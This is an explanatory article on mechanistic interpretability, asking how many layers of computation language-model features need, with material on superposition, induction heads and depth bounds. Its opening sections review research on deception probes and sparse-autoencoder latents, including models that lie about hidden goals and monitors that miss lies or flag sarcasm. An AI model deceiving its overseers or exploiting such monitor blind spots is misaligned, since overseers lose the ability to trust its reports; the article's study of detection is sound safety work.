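# Whether the features found in language models come from shallow circuits

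## How a language model computes, and what features and circuits are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how each set of numbers is computed from the one before. In language models, the systems behind chatbots, they have reported internal signals that seem to represent a word, a place, a plan or a step of reasoning. They call such a signal a feature, meaning a property of the input that a model represents internally and uses. These reports often don't establish how much computation produces the signal. A model might look it up from the current word, or it might need many layers of processing with intermediate results.

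Suppose a researcher finds a unit inside a model that becomes active on passages about deceiving people. The unit may track an intent to deceive, or only words such as "lie" and "betray". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour among the field's goals. Anyone who monitors a model with this unit needs to know which it tracks, because a word detector would flag a spy novel and miss cases where the model misleads a user in bland language.

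Several published detectors seem to rely on surface cues. Some of these detectors are probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a chosen property from a model's internal activity. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025 on honest material that sounds deceptive: open sarcasm, a medieval peasant with a peasant's beliefs, and a deceptive line that the model had only to recite or translate. The probes often flagged this material as deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) points to style as one cause. Probes trained on narrow data appeared to respond to hedging and shorter replies, while probes trained on more varied data generalised beyond such cues.

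*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite failure in a party game that rewards a hidden leader for denying the role. It studied latents, the units of a large dictionary that a separate small network, a sparse autoencoder, learns from a model's activity. Latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The paper describes its work as preliminary and ran each model only 2 to 30 times, so it is weak evidence about latents in general. It does show that a latent's label can fit the texts it was based on even if the latent stays inactive when a monitor would need it.

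The sharpest tests separate truth from what usually accompanies it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions like "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. A probe that tracks obedience rates the wrong answer as more truthful. Two other tests separate truth from the likelihood of the answer and from the beliefs of a persona. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests, but a new linear probe passed them all. Probes also transfer badly from one kind of lie to another. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), a standard linear probe scored 0.84 on lies about the model's own identity and 0.13 on false denials of hazardous knowledge. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score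 means the probe tends to rank lies as more truthful than honest answers. Latents worked about as well as the raw activity.

By contrast, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that could not have come from reading the text alone. It used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, but one of them does have it and is lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, yet a probe told the two models apart with a score of 99.5% on the same kind of scale. The probe detects statements that contradict what the model has learned, which is narrower than detecting intent. The score also doesn't show how many layers of computation the model needed to produce the signal, which can only be found by examining how the model computes.

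### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes a sequence of tokens and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer, which much interpretability work describes in terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

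The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. This is the token's embedding. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It starts off the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers never overwrite the stream. They add to it, so after layer *n* it is a plain sum:

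*x*ₙ = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *n*

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. Its many heads work in parallel, and each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, reads information from their streams, and adds the weighted mixture to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies the results by a second matrix, and adds the output to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into scores for the next token.

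Models with zero or one layer are the easiest place to see what layers contribute. A zero-layer model goes straight from embedding to unembedding, so its prediction can depend only on the current token. It can learn at most which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding one attention layer without an MLP lets the model also learn patterns in which a token A, somewhere earlier in the text, changes the odds that C follows B.

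With two attention layers, a model also develops induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose the invented name "Velkin Orsa" occurs once, and "Velkin" comes up again later. In the first layer, a head at the position of "Orsa" copies in the information that the previous token was "Velkin". In the second layer, a head at the new "Velkin" attends to the position that carries this information and raises the score of "Orsa" as the next token. The second head needs the first head's output, so the two cannot be in the same layer.

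All attention heads in a layer read the residual stream as it was before the layer began, so none can use the output of another head in the same layer. A computation in which each step needs the previous step's result must therefore run over successive layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, or 192 sequential operations if you count attention and MLP separately.

That number is a maximum. The stream is a sum, so whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it, and layer 90 can read the original embedding as directly as layer 1 can. A signal in a late layer may therefore be many steps from the token or only one.

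A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one new token. To write a reply, the model appends that token to the text and runs again. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Attention at layer 10 reads other positions as they stand at layer 10, so it can't use anything the model computes at layer 60. The next pass embeds the new token before the first layer, so every layer can then use it. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering therefore gets another full run through the layers for each token, though only the choice of token returns to the first layer. This lets a computation continue for as long as the text allows. The dispute over features and shallow circuits is about a single pass, where the number of layers limits the length of the computation.

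### Features as directions

To explain a model's intermediate computations, we need to choose which quantities to examine. Single neurons are a poor choice because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the review by Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads and whole layers are no better as units.

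Most researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries of a vector, and the vector can contain more or less of it. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". On this view a vector inside the model is approximately a sum,

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active on the present input, and *b* is a constant. Most of the *f*s are zero at any moment, because most properties are absent from most text.

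A vector with 1,000 entries has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into a shorter vector and then recover the list. A network kept only as many features as it had dimensions when the features were active most of the time. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them than it had dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

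For example, suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three equal arrows 120 degrees apart. Each arrow here has length 1. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow and replaces any negative result with zero. When only feature A is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The negatives become zero, so the network recovers the features exactly. When A and B are both active at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so A and B each come back at half strength. When all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

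Whether the scheme helps depends on how often such collisions happen. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the three are active together in about 0.7% of cases. If each is active half the time, this happens in half of all cases, and the network performs better if it drops one feature and stores the other two without interference.

Large models are under much more pressure to pack features into shared dimensions. *A Mathematical Framework* estimates that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the residual stream as it has dimensions. This packing causes interference. When one feature is active, the readings for features with overlapping directions shift slightly too. A reading along a "deception" direction can therefore rise slightly because a feature unrelated to deception is active.

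Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the packing. Bricken and colleagues rewrote the activity of 512 neurons in terms of 4,096 latents, many of which responded to one recognisable kind of text. They left open whether models are in some basic sense made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. A latent is a candidate feature, and it counts as a feature only if the model also uses it. Gupta and colleagues warn that both autoencoders and probes may pick up statistical regularities that the model's later computation does not rely on.

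The idea that models store features in this additive way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* stated it as the claim that features correspond to directions. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this wording combined two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, meaning that it is a single direction and varies only in strength. The second is that features add and scale. Two features present together are represented by the sum of their vectors, and a stronger feature is represented by a longer vector in the same direction. Olah considers the second claim much more fundamental. Most methods would survive with small changes if features turned out to have several dimensions, but researchers would have to rethink even how to read a model's weights if features did not add and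 scale.

Evidence that some features have several dimensions prompted Olah's note. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that two openly available models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, place the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. They count a feature as truly multidimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that these models use them to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Saturday. The circles are compatible with adding and scaling. The angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the intensity, so each day still has its own direction, and a probe for "Wednesday" would work as usual.

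The hypothesis covers only how feature values map to the stored vector, not how the model computes those values. *Toy Models* points out that they are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Computing them may take one layer or fifty, and a clean direction for "deception" would look the same either way.

### Features joined into circuits

A circuit consists of the parts of a model that compute a given feature or output, along with the connections between those parts. Engels and colleagues compare a model's features to variables and its circuits to the programs that process them. In an early example, researchers found that an image classifier combines line detectors into curve detectors.

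The connections between features are in the model's weights. A layer that computes feature A adds A's direction to the residual stream, which later layers read. Multiplying the first layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives the strength of the link between them, even if they are thirty layers apart. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. If two features are at different token positions, attention has to move the information between them, and whether it does depends on the text. Researchers usually draw the connections as a graph with arrows from earlier layers to later ones. An attribution graph is a graph of this kind for a single prompt.

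Very different circuits could activate the deception unit. One possible circuit runs straight from the embeddings of words such as "lie" to the unit. In another, earlier layers compute what a speaker believes and what the speaker says, and a later layer compares the two, which requires both to be in the stream already. Either circuit would switch the unit on for a story whose narrator announces that a character is lying.

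## What makes a feature non-trivial and a circuit shallow

The two possible circuits for the deception unit differ both in what they track and in how many steps they need. These differences occur together here, so they are easy to confuse. The claim that features reduce to shallow circuits can mean that a feature is a surface feature, whose activity you could reproduce from the current token or a short token pattern. It can also mean that the feature can be computed from the embedding in a few sequential steps, where a step is one layer's work on the result of an earlier layer.

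A surface feature needs few steps almost by definition, but a feature that needs few steps can still go beyond the surface. Suppose the invented name "Velkin Orsa" appears in a text, and a model later continues "Velkin" with "Orsa". This takes two steps, yet the model can't be using a lookup table learned in training, because the name is new. Even one step can be enough. An attention head that attends evenly to every word of a film review, and averages how favourable the words are, tracks the tone of the whole review, which no short token pattern can reproduce. Evidence that a latent is more than a word detector is therefore weak evidence that it takes many steps to compute.

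### Three kinds of depth

The depth of a feature can also mean several things. Layer position is the layer at which a researcher reads the feature. Realised depth is the number of steps the model uses to compute it. Required depth is the fewest steps in which any circuit could compute it to a stated accuracy on stated inputs.

Suppose the MLP in layer 1 recognises French words and adds a "French" direction to the residual stream. Unless a later layer removes that direction, a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 20 may well learn a latent for it. That latent would have a layer position of 20 and a realised depth of 1.

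If each layer counts as one step, the three quantities have a fixed order:

required depth ≤ realised depth ≤ layer position

The model's own circuit is one of the circuits that could compute the feature, so required depth can't exceed realised depth. The model's circuit can use only the layers up to the point where the researcher reads the feature, so a feature found at layer 2 has a circuit of at most two steps.

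The gap between position and realised depth shows up even in tiny models. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, most second-layer heads read little of what the first layer had written. They sit in layer 2 and do roughly one step's work. (A software bug distorted the original chart of these connections, and the group later posted a corrected one.)

### From bigram tables to intermediate results

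The same small models, which have attention layers but no MLPs, provide the examples at the lower end of a scale from lookup to longer computation. The scale is a provisional way to compare features, and nobody has established it as a measure.

The shallowest model has no layers. It is the product *U* *E* of the unembedding matrix *U* and the embedding matrix *E*. This product is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the amount by which one token raises another's score as the next token. It is called a bigram table because a bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens.

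One attention layer adds patterns of the form "A … B C", known as skip-trigrams. A head has four matrices. *Q* and *K* turn the vectors at the current position and an earlier one into a query and a key, and the dot product of the two sets how much the head attends to the earlier position. *V* and *O* determine what the head reads there and writes to the current position. Multiplying these matrices out gives two more tables over the vocabulary:

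query-key table = *E*ᵀ *Q*ᵀ *K* *E*

output-value table = *U* *O* *V* *E*

The query-key entry for B and A measures how strongly B attends to an earlier A. The output-value entry for C and A measures how much attending to A raises the score of C. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

These tables can produce behaviour that looks like knowledge. If "Israel" had occurred earlier, one head raised the odds of "nes" after "K", which begins "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. The tables' errors reveal how they work. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the odds of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its output depends on the token it attends to, not the token it attends from. Anthropic later found the tables hard to reproduce because they depended on fine details of training. In the best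 runs, about 25 to 75% of the entries were interpretable skip-trigrams, and the team advised being suspicious of any table with less than about 10%.

Two attention layers make induction possible. In a text that contains A B and later A again, the first-layer head adds a transformed copy of A's embedding to the stream at B. The second-layer head at the final A forms its query from A's embedding, and this query matches the key at B, which now contains the copy of A. With subscripts for the two layers, the table that governs the match is

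*E*ᵀ *Q*₂ᵀ *K*₂ *O*₁ *V*₁ *E*

and it needs large values on its diagonal, where each token meets itself. The factors *O*₁ *V*₁ come from the first layer's head, and they are what separates this product from an ordinary query-key table. Once the second head attends to B, its output-value table, *U* *O*₂ *V*₂ *E*, raises the score of B itself. This table too needs a large diagonal. *How Transformers Get Rich* proves that one head per layer is enough: *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) has the first layer store each token together with its predecessor and the second layer find the match by dot product.

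Elhage and colleagues checked the account in two ways. First, they computed both tables' eigenvalues, which are mostly positive if tokens tend to match or promote themselves. Every induction head was at the extreme positive end for both tables. Second, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though ordinary statistics about which token follows another are useless on such a text.

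*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single layer would need to be very large to do the same. The proof uses a text of *k* bits with a slot before each bit. One slot holds a question mark and the others hold zeros. The text ends with another question mark, and the correct output is the bit after the first one. In a single attention layer, the position of the first question mark does not change the weights on the bits relative to each other, so the bits together contribute the same summary wherever it is. Any bit could be the answer, so this summary has to contain all *k*. The number of heads times the width times the numerical precision must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model needs only a constant number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the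 length.

This doesn't exclude every one-layer model. For one with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product of these is about 147,000, far more than the roughly 500 bits in a text of 1,000 tokens in this format. So a claim about required depth also needs a limit on the circuit's size. Sanford and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two-layer models learned the task, but one-layer models were hard to train on it. Longer patterns don't necessarily need more layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers can match on the last *k* tokens instead of just the last one, for any *k*.

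The depth a model actually uses for a task can change as it learns. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracked small transformers as they learned to take answers from examples earlier in the input. Early in training, first-layer heads contributed directly to the output, perhaps through skip-trigrams. In the finished model, removing that direct path but keeping the induction circuit lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

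At the next level, the model computes an intermediate result and then uses it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a toy example called 2-hop induction. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is *a*. The previous *a* is followed by *b*, so ordinary induction predicts *b*. In the 2-hop task, the model goes from that *b* to the one before it and returns the next letter, *c*. All the letters are in the text, but the model has to find the right *b* before it can look up the *c*.

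In ordinary language, the text may not contain the intermediate result. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Chicago, a model might work out Illinois and use it to find Springfield. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces a circuit of this kind, from city to state to capital, whose intermediate steps respond to steering. A correct answer alone wouldn't show that a model has such a circuit, because a skip-trigram that links "Chicago" and "capital" to "Springfield" would give the same answer in one step.

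The rungs don't correspond neatly to numbers of steps. An induction head already uses an earlier layer's copy of the previous token, and a circuit with an intermediate result may have only two steps. The lower rungs also come from models without MLPs, although MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues call this omission a major weakness of their work. An MLP can combine several properties at one position in a single step, which the scale doesn't account for.

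### Proposed marks of a non-trivial feature

Researchers have used several tests to separate trivial features from non-trivial ones, and the tests don't all address the same claim. A useful test case is a hypothetical latent that is active whenever a text repeats an earlier passage. A known two-step circuit could compute it.

A common requirement is that the latent not depend on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests this by inserting tokens associated with a latent into text that contains no reasoning and checking whether the latent activates. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) sets an explicit criterion and applies it to 1,000 sampled latents. A language model reads ten strong activations of each latent. The latent passes if one semantic or functional concept is the best explanation for at least six of them and no surface rule, such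 as one based on fixed phrases, names, markup or local syntax, is sufficient by itself.

Ten strong activations can show only whether a concept is present when a latent is active. Anthropic distinguishes this property, specificity, from sensitivity, the chance that the latent is active when the concept is present. The deception latents that did not activate during lies lacked sensitivity. A paraphrase test can check for this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* rewrites the passages on which a latent is most active, looking for wordings that keep the meaning but do not activate the latent.

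The repetition latent passes the token test because it detects repetition of any tokens, even random ones. It fails the paraphrase test because rewording the second passage removes the repetition. A latent for rhyme would also fail, since rewording would remove the rhyme. Stability under paraphrase is therefore a good sign that a feature tracks meaning, but it doesn't reliably show how many steps the model needs to compute the feature.

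A feature must also pass some test of whether it affects the model's output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) looks for latents that do, and improves how a classifier generalises by removing those that a person judges irrelevant to its task. Passing such a test doesn't show that a feature is non-trivial, though. The embedding of "Barack" would pass because it raises the score of "Obama", yet no layer has to compute it.

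Another check is to look for the same latent in a null model, such as a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that a latent may need no learned computation to get a high auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a written description predicts the latent's activity. A latent that is absent from the random network can still be trivial, since even a bigram table has to be learned and would be absent too.

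Only the comparison with a one-layer model directly tests how much depth a feature requires. If a one-layer model of similar size can learn to reproduce a latent's activity, then a one-step circuit exists, regardless of the layer where the latent was found. Failure is harder to interpret because the one-layer model may have trained badly or been too narrow, and even a clear failure shows only that one layer is too few. For a few tasks, there are proofs that one layer is not enough. Besides induction, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists recognizing correctly nested brackets, which no single-layer transformer of fixed size can do for texts of every length. Most features of interest, such as deception, have no definition precise enough for a proof.

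### The strong feature hypothesis and its critics

These tests assume that there is a definite feature to examine. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, questions how far that assumption holds. The post distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, which it considers well supported, is that models represent some or many features as directions. The strong version is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Much work with sparse autoencoders also assumes monosemanticity, meaning that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If the strong version and monosemanticity both hold, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model's whole computation.

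The post's main counterexample is a loop counter, a variable that a program may use to track how many times it has repeated an operation. The variable has a precise role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and you can understand it only if you understand the program. A language model could have such variables and even store them as directions, but someone who read the texts on which one was active would probably find no common theme. According to the post, there is no reason for models to lack such variables unless forward passes can do only "shallow" computation, which it calls a very strong claim. It doesn't specify how many steps count as "shallow".

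Researchers often rank latents by how well a description of the text predicts their activity. This ranking favours latents close to the input or output and penalises latents that keep a count. If a catalogue consists mostly of surface features, the ranking may be part of the reason.

Another of the post's examples is a latent for Arabic text, which might only classify letters of the Arabic alphabet or might also respond to grammar, which would be much harder to explain mechanically. Reporting that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't explain how it does so. A latent's role can also vary with the circuit. In small models, the post's author found latents that carried the number of a noun, singular or plural, in circuits for relative clauses. Many of them seemed to have a narrower role when judged by the texts on which they were most active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What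 Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, similarly criticise reading meaning from activations alone. They infer a latent's role from the model's weights, then test that inference by removing the latent.

A deeper objection is that a system can act on knowledge without storing it as a variable. The post takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose one move over another because that move came out better in a search through many possible continuations. The choice is stored somewhere in the system, but the reasons for it may not be stored anywhere as a single quantity. On this view, circuits come first and features are sometimes a by-product. The example shows that tacit computation is possible, but the post's author would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

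The disagreement affects how many undiscovered features researchers should expect. In Anthropic's notes, Olah observed that a dictionary with 13 million latents had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model also had information about small coffee shops there. He took this to suggest that there are at least a hundred times as many features, most of them very rare. According to the post, this inference works only if a model must devote a direction to each thing it has information about. Neither side has decisive evidence. A commenter on the post doubted that existing methods could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. The post's author answered that if stronger versions were true, wide enough dictionaries should settle on one set of features, and that as far as the author knew, nobody had seen this even in toy models.

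Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and argue that the field has failed because of a flawed foundational assumption. They point out that Google DeepMind deprioritised such work in March 2025, but this is weak evidence about what models compute. The post on the strong hypothesis reaches the milder conclusion that finding features is useful for discovering examples of worrying behaviour, but that probably no one could guarantee a model's safety by listing all its features.

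In a separate forum exchange, a critic argued that sparse autoencoders find abstract properties of words and text, not of the things the text describes. The critic said a model might represent the word "king", and even text about conflicts between farmers and bandits, without representing how such conflicts produce kings. A defender replied that models learn to predict text, so features that explain the next word are the right ones to look for. The defender gave the example of a gender feature whose removal changes the probabilities of pronouns. The defender didn't expect that feature to also cover the biology of eggs and sperm, at least in a model as small as Pythia-70M.

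Another participant argued that a model would benefit from computing a widely useful fact once and reusing it in many later inferences. One could test this by removing a gender latent and checking whether both the model's pronouns and its answers about reproductive biology change. If both change, it is harder to argue that the latent represents only words. The result would not show how many steps it takes to compute the latent, because a first-layer lookup on words such as "she" and "mother" could feed both uses.

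## How much depth tasks need and how much models use

Complexity theorists have worked out how many layers a transformer needs for several precisely defined tasks, though nobody can prove how many steps a feature such as deception requires. The theorists' results show how much a circuit can do in a few steps. Other researchers have measured how trained language models use their layers, which gives indirect evidence of how many steps the models' computations actually take.

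### Why every feature is shallow in one formal sense

Complexity theorists study parallel computation with circuits of simple gates. These circuits are mathematical objects, unlike the circuits that interpretability researchers look for inside a trained model. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least, or at most, a fixed number of them are 1. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size, which means that the number of gates can grow with the input's length, up to a fixed power of that length, while the depth stays the same.

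*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve any problem outside TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. The theorem assumes that the model's numbers have a precision of order log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and that its MLPs need little working memory. This precision is enough to identify any position in the text, but no single vector can hold the whole of a long text, so each layer has to divide the work among the positions and do it in parallel. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can simulate that work. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than practical models use.

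By this standard, every feature that a model computes in a single pass is shallow, because the depth of its circuit doesn't grow with the length of the text. The standard is too coarse for the dispute about features, since a one-step lookup and a 90-step computation in a 96-layer model both count as constant depth. A claim that a feature comes from a shallow circuit is informative only if it includes the number of steps.

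The theorem applies only to exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on short ones. It also doesn't cover models that write tokens and then read them back. Most impossibility results that follow from the theorem also depend on unproven conjectures. For example, fixed-depth transformers can't solve every system of linear equations, unless TC⁰ contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

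Constant depth can still be enough to compute something that is not a property of any short token pattern, such as the remainder in a division. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, construct a seven-layer transformer that divides small whole numbers and returns both the quotient and the remainder.

### Eight lookups in five layers

A task that sounds like a long chain of steps can need far fewer layers than the chain has links. In *k*-hop induction, the general form of the 2-hop task, a model repeats the induction lookup *k* times. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* proves that a transformer can do this with

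⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. One attention head per layer is enough, and the width doesn't have to grow with the text or the number of hops.

Take eight hops from the last letter of this string:

H I G H F G E F D E C D B C A B A

The previous A is followed by B, the previous B by C, and so on up to I. A model that followed the chain one hop at a time would need eight lookups in sequence. A model can use fewer layers because every position can do lookups at the same time.

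The first two layers work like an ordinary induction head. After them, each position holds a pointer to the place one hop away, so the last A points to B. In layer 3, each position reads the pointer stored at the place it points to. The last A reads B's pointer and now points to C, two hops away. In the same layer, C reads D's pointer and now points to E. In layer 4, the last A reads C's new pointer and reaches E, four hops away. E's pointer now also covers four hops and leads to I. In layer 5, the last A reads that pointer and reaches I, eight hops away.

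| Position | After layer 2 (1 hop) | After layer 3 (2 hops) | After layer 4 (4 hops) | After layer 5 (8 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last A | B | C | E | I |
| C on the chain | D | E | G | none |
| E on the chain | F | G | I | none |

Each round doubles the number of hops a pointer covers. Eight hops take three doublings on top of the first two layers, and sixteen hops take only one more layer.

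Whether a transformer could do *k*-hop induction with even fewer layers depends on a conjecture. The proof compares a transformer to a network of computers with small memories that exchange messages in rounds, where one layer roughly corresponds to one round. Suppose these computers have to tell whether *N* points form one ring or two rings of half the size. All known methods seem to need on the order of log *N* rounds, and the conjecture is that no faster method exists. If it is true, *k*-hop induction requires on the order of log *k* layers. This lower bound applies when *k* grows as a power of the text's length, up to the square root of that length, and when the number of heads times the width stays somewhat below *k*. A much wider model might need fewer layers.

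Trained models follow the formula closely. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* reports experiments with transformers of two to six layers, trained on 0 to 16 hops in strings of 100 letters. The four-layer model did well on up to four hops, the five-layer model on up to eight, and the six-layer model on up to sixteen. Many of the attention patterns matched the pointers that the construction uses as intermediate results.

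A circuit for eight hops therefore has only five steps, yet it computes pointers that don't appear in the text and then uses them.

### Shortcuts for tracking a state

The same saving is possible when a text describes a series of changes and the model has to keep track of the current state. Theorists describe such tasks with finite automata. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule δ for how each input changes the state:

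*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here *q*ₜ is the state after input *t*, and σₜ is that input. A model that applied the rule once per layer would need as many layers as there are inputs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a transformer a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of inputs. They look for shortcuts of moderate width, because a wide enough network could memorise every sequence.

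"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows as the logarithm of the number of inputs. The shortcut combines the state changes first and works out the states at the end. Each input acts as a table that gives the new state for every old state. A layer can merge two neighbouring tables into one without knowing which state the automaton is in. Each layer merges pairs of tables from the layer before, so seven layers are enough for 100 inputs.

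Some automata need even less depth. One layer is enough to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s (parity), because attention can add up the 1s and the MLP can convert the total to odd or even. Two layers are enough to track the position of a walker who moves left and right between two walls, for any number of moves and any distance between the walls. The two-layer construction uses an operation that standard transformers lack, and without it the MLPs have to be much wider or the network deeper.

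More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that constant depth is enough for a large class of automata, those that break down into counters and resettable memories. The best-known exception is *A*₅. In this task, the model tracks the order of five objects while each input rearranges them by an even permutation (one made of an even number of swaps). No transformer of constant depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can do this for sequences of every length unless TC⁰ equals the class NC¹, which most theorists doubt.

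Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution. The more complex automata needed more layers.

These shortcuts failed when the data changed. In the parity task, accuracy fell when the share of 1s differed from that in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which updates its state after every input, remained perfectly accurate. The researchers think the transformers count the 1s and then convert the count into an answer, so they fail on counts that were rare in training.

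If this is right, a probe could read the correct running parity at every position even though the model never computes one position's parity from the last. A researcher who took the probe's success as evidence of step-by-step tracking would infer up to 100 steps when the circuit might have only one. Tests on unusual counts could reveal the error, but more tests on ordinary data probably wouldn't.

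### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

The log-depth results also show how long a text a model of a given depth can handle. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with

4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5

layers can do the work of any finite automaton on *n* tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, this guarantees success on strings of up to 64 tokens, and with 80 layers on strings of up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000, but these figures leave out the rounding.

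They also study graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path links two points in a network. The solution doubles distances, as in *k*-hop induction. Two points have a path of at most eight links if some midpoint is at most four links from each. For a network of 128 points, 32 layers are enough. But the construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space for *n* points, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. Some of its heads also read ahead in the text, which ordinary language models can't do. The result is therefore weak evidence about how today's chatbots handle networks.

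Both constructions simplify attention and let each layer ignore chosen parts of the residual stream. To see whether real training gives similar numbers, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on *A*₅ with sequences of up to 1,024 inputs. For each depth from 6 to 24 layers, they recorded the last position at which the best run was still at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line

*d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

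where *d* is the number of layers. Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theoretical formula. According to this line, 6 layers reach about 23 inputs and 24 layers about 310. Extra width helped far less: in six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven inputs.

This is clear evidence that transformers can learn to use their depth when a task requires it. However, the fit covers only the best runs on one artificial task. Models also don't always learn what they could in principle compute. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites one test in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, and another in which transformers had more trouble learning connectivity as the graphs grew.

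### Which layers build on earlier ones

In 2016, before transformers existed, Veit, Wilber and Belongie suggested that residual networks behave like ensembles of relatively shallow networks. In a residual network, as in a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, so many layers can contribute to the result without depending much on one another.

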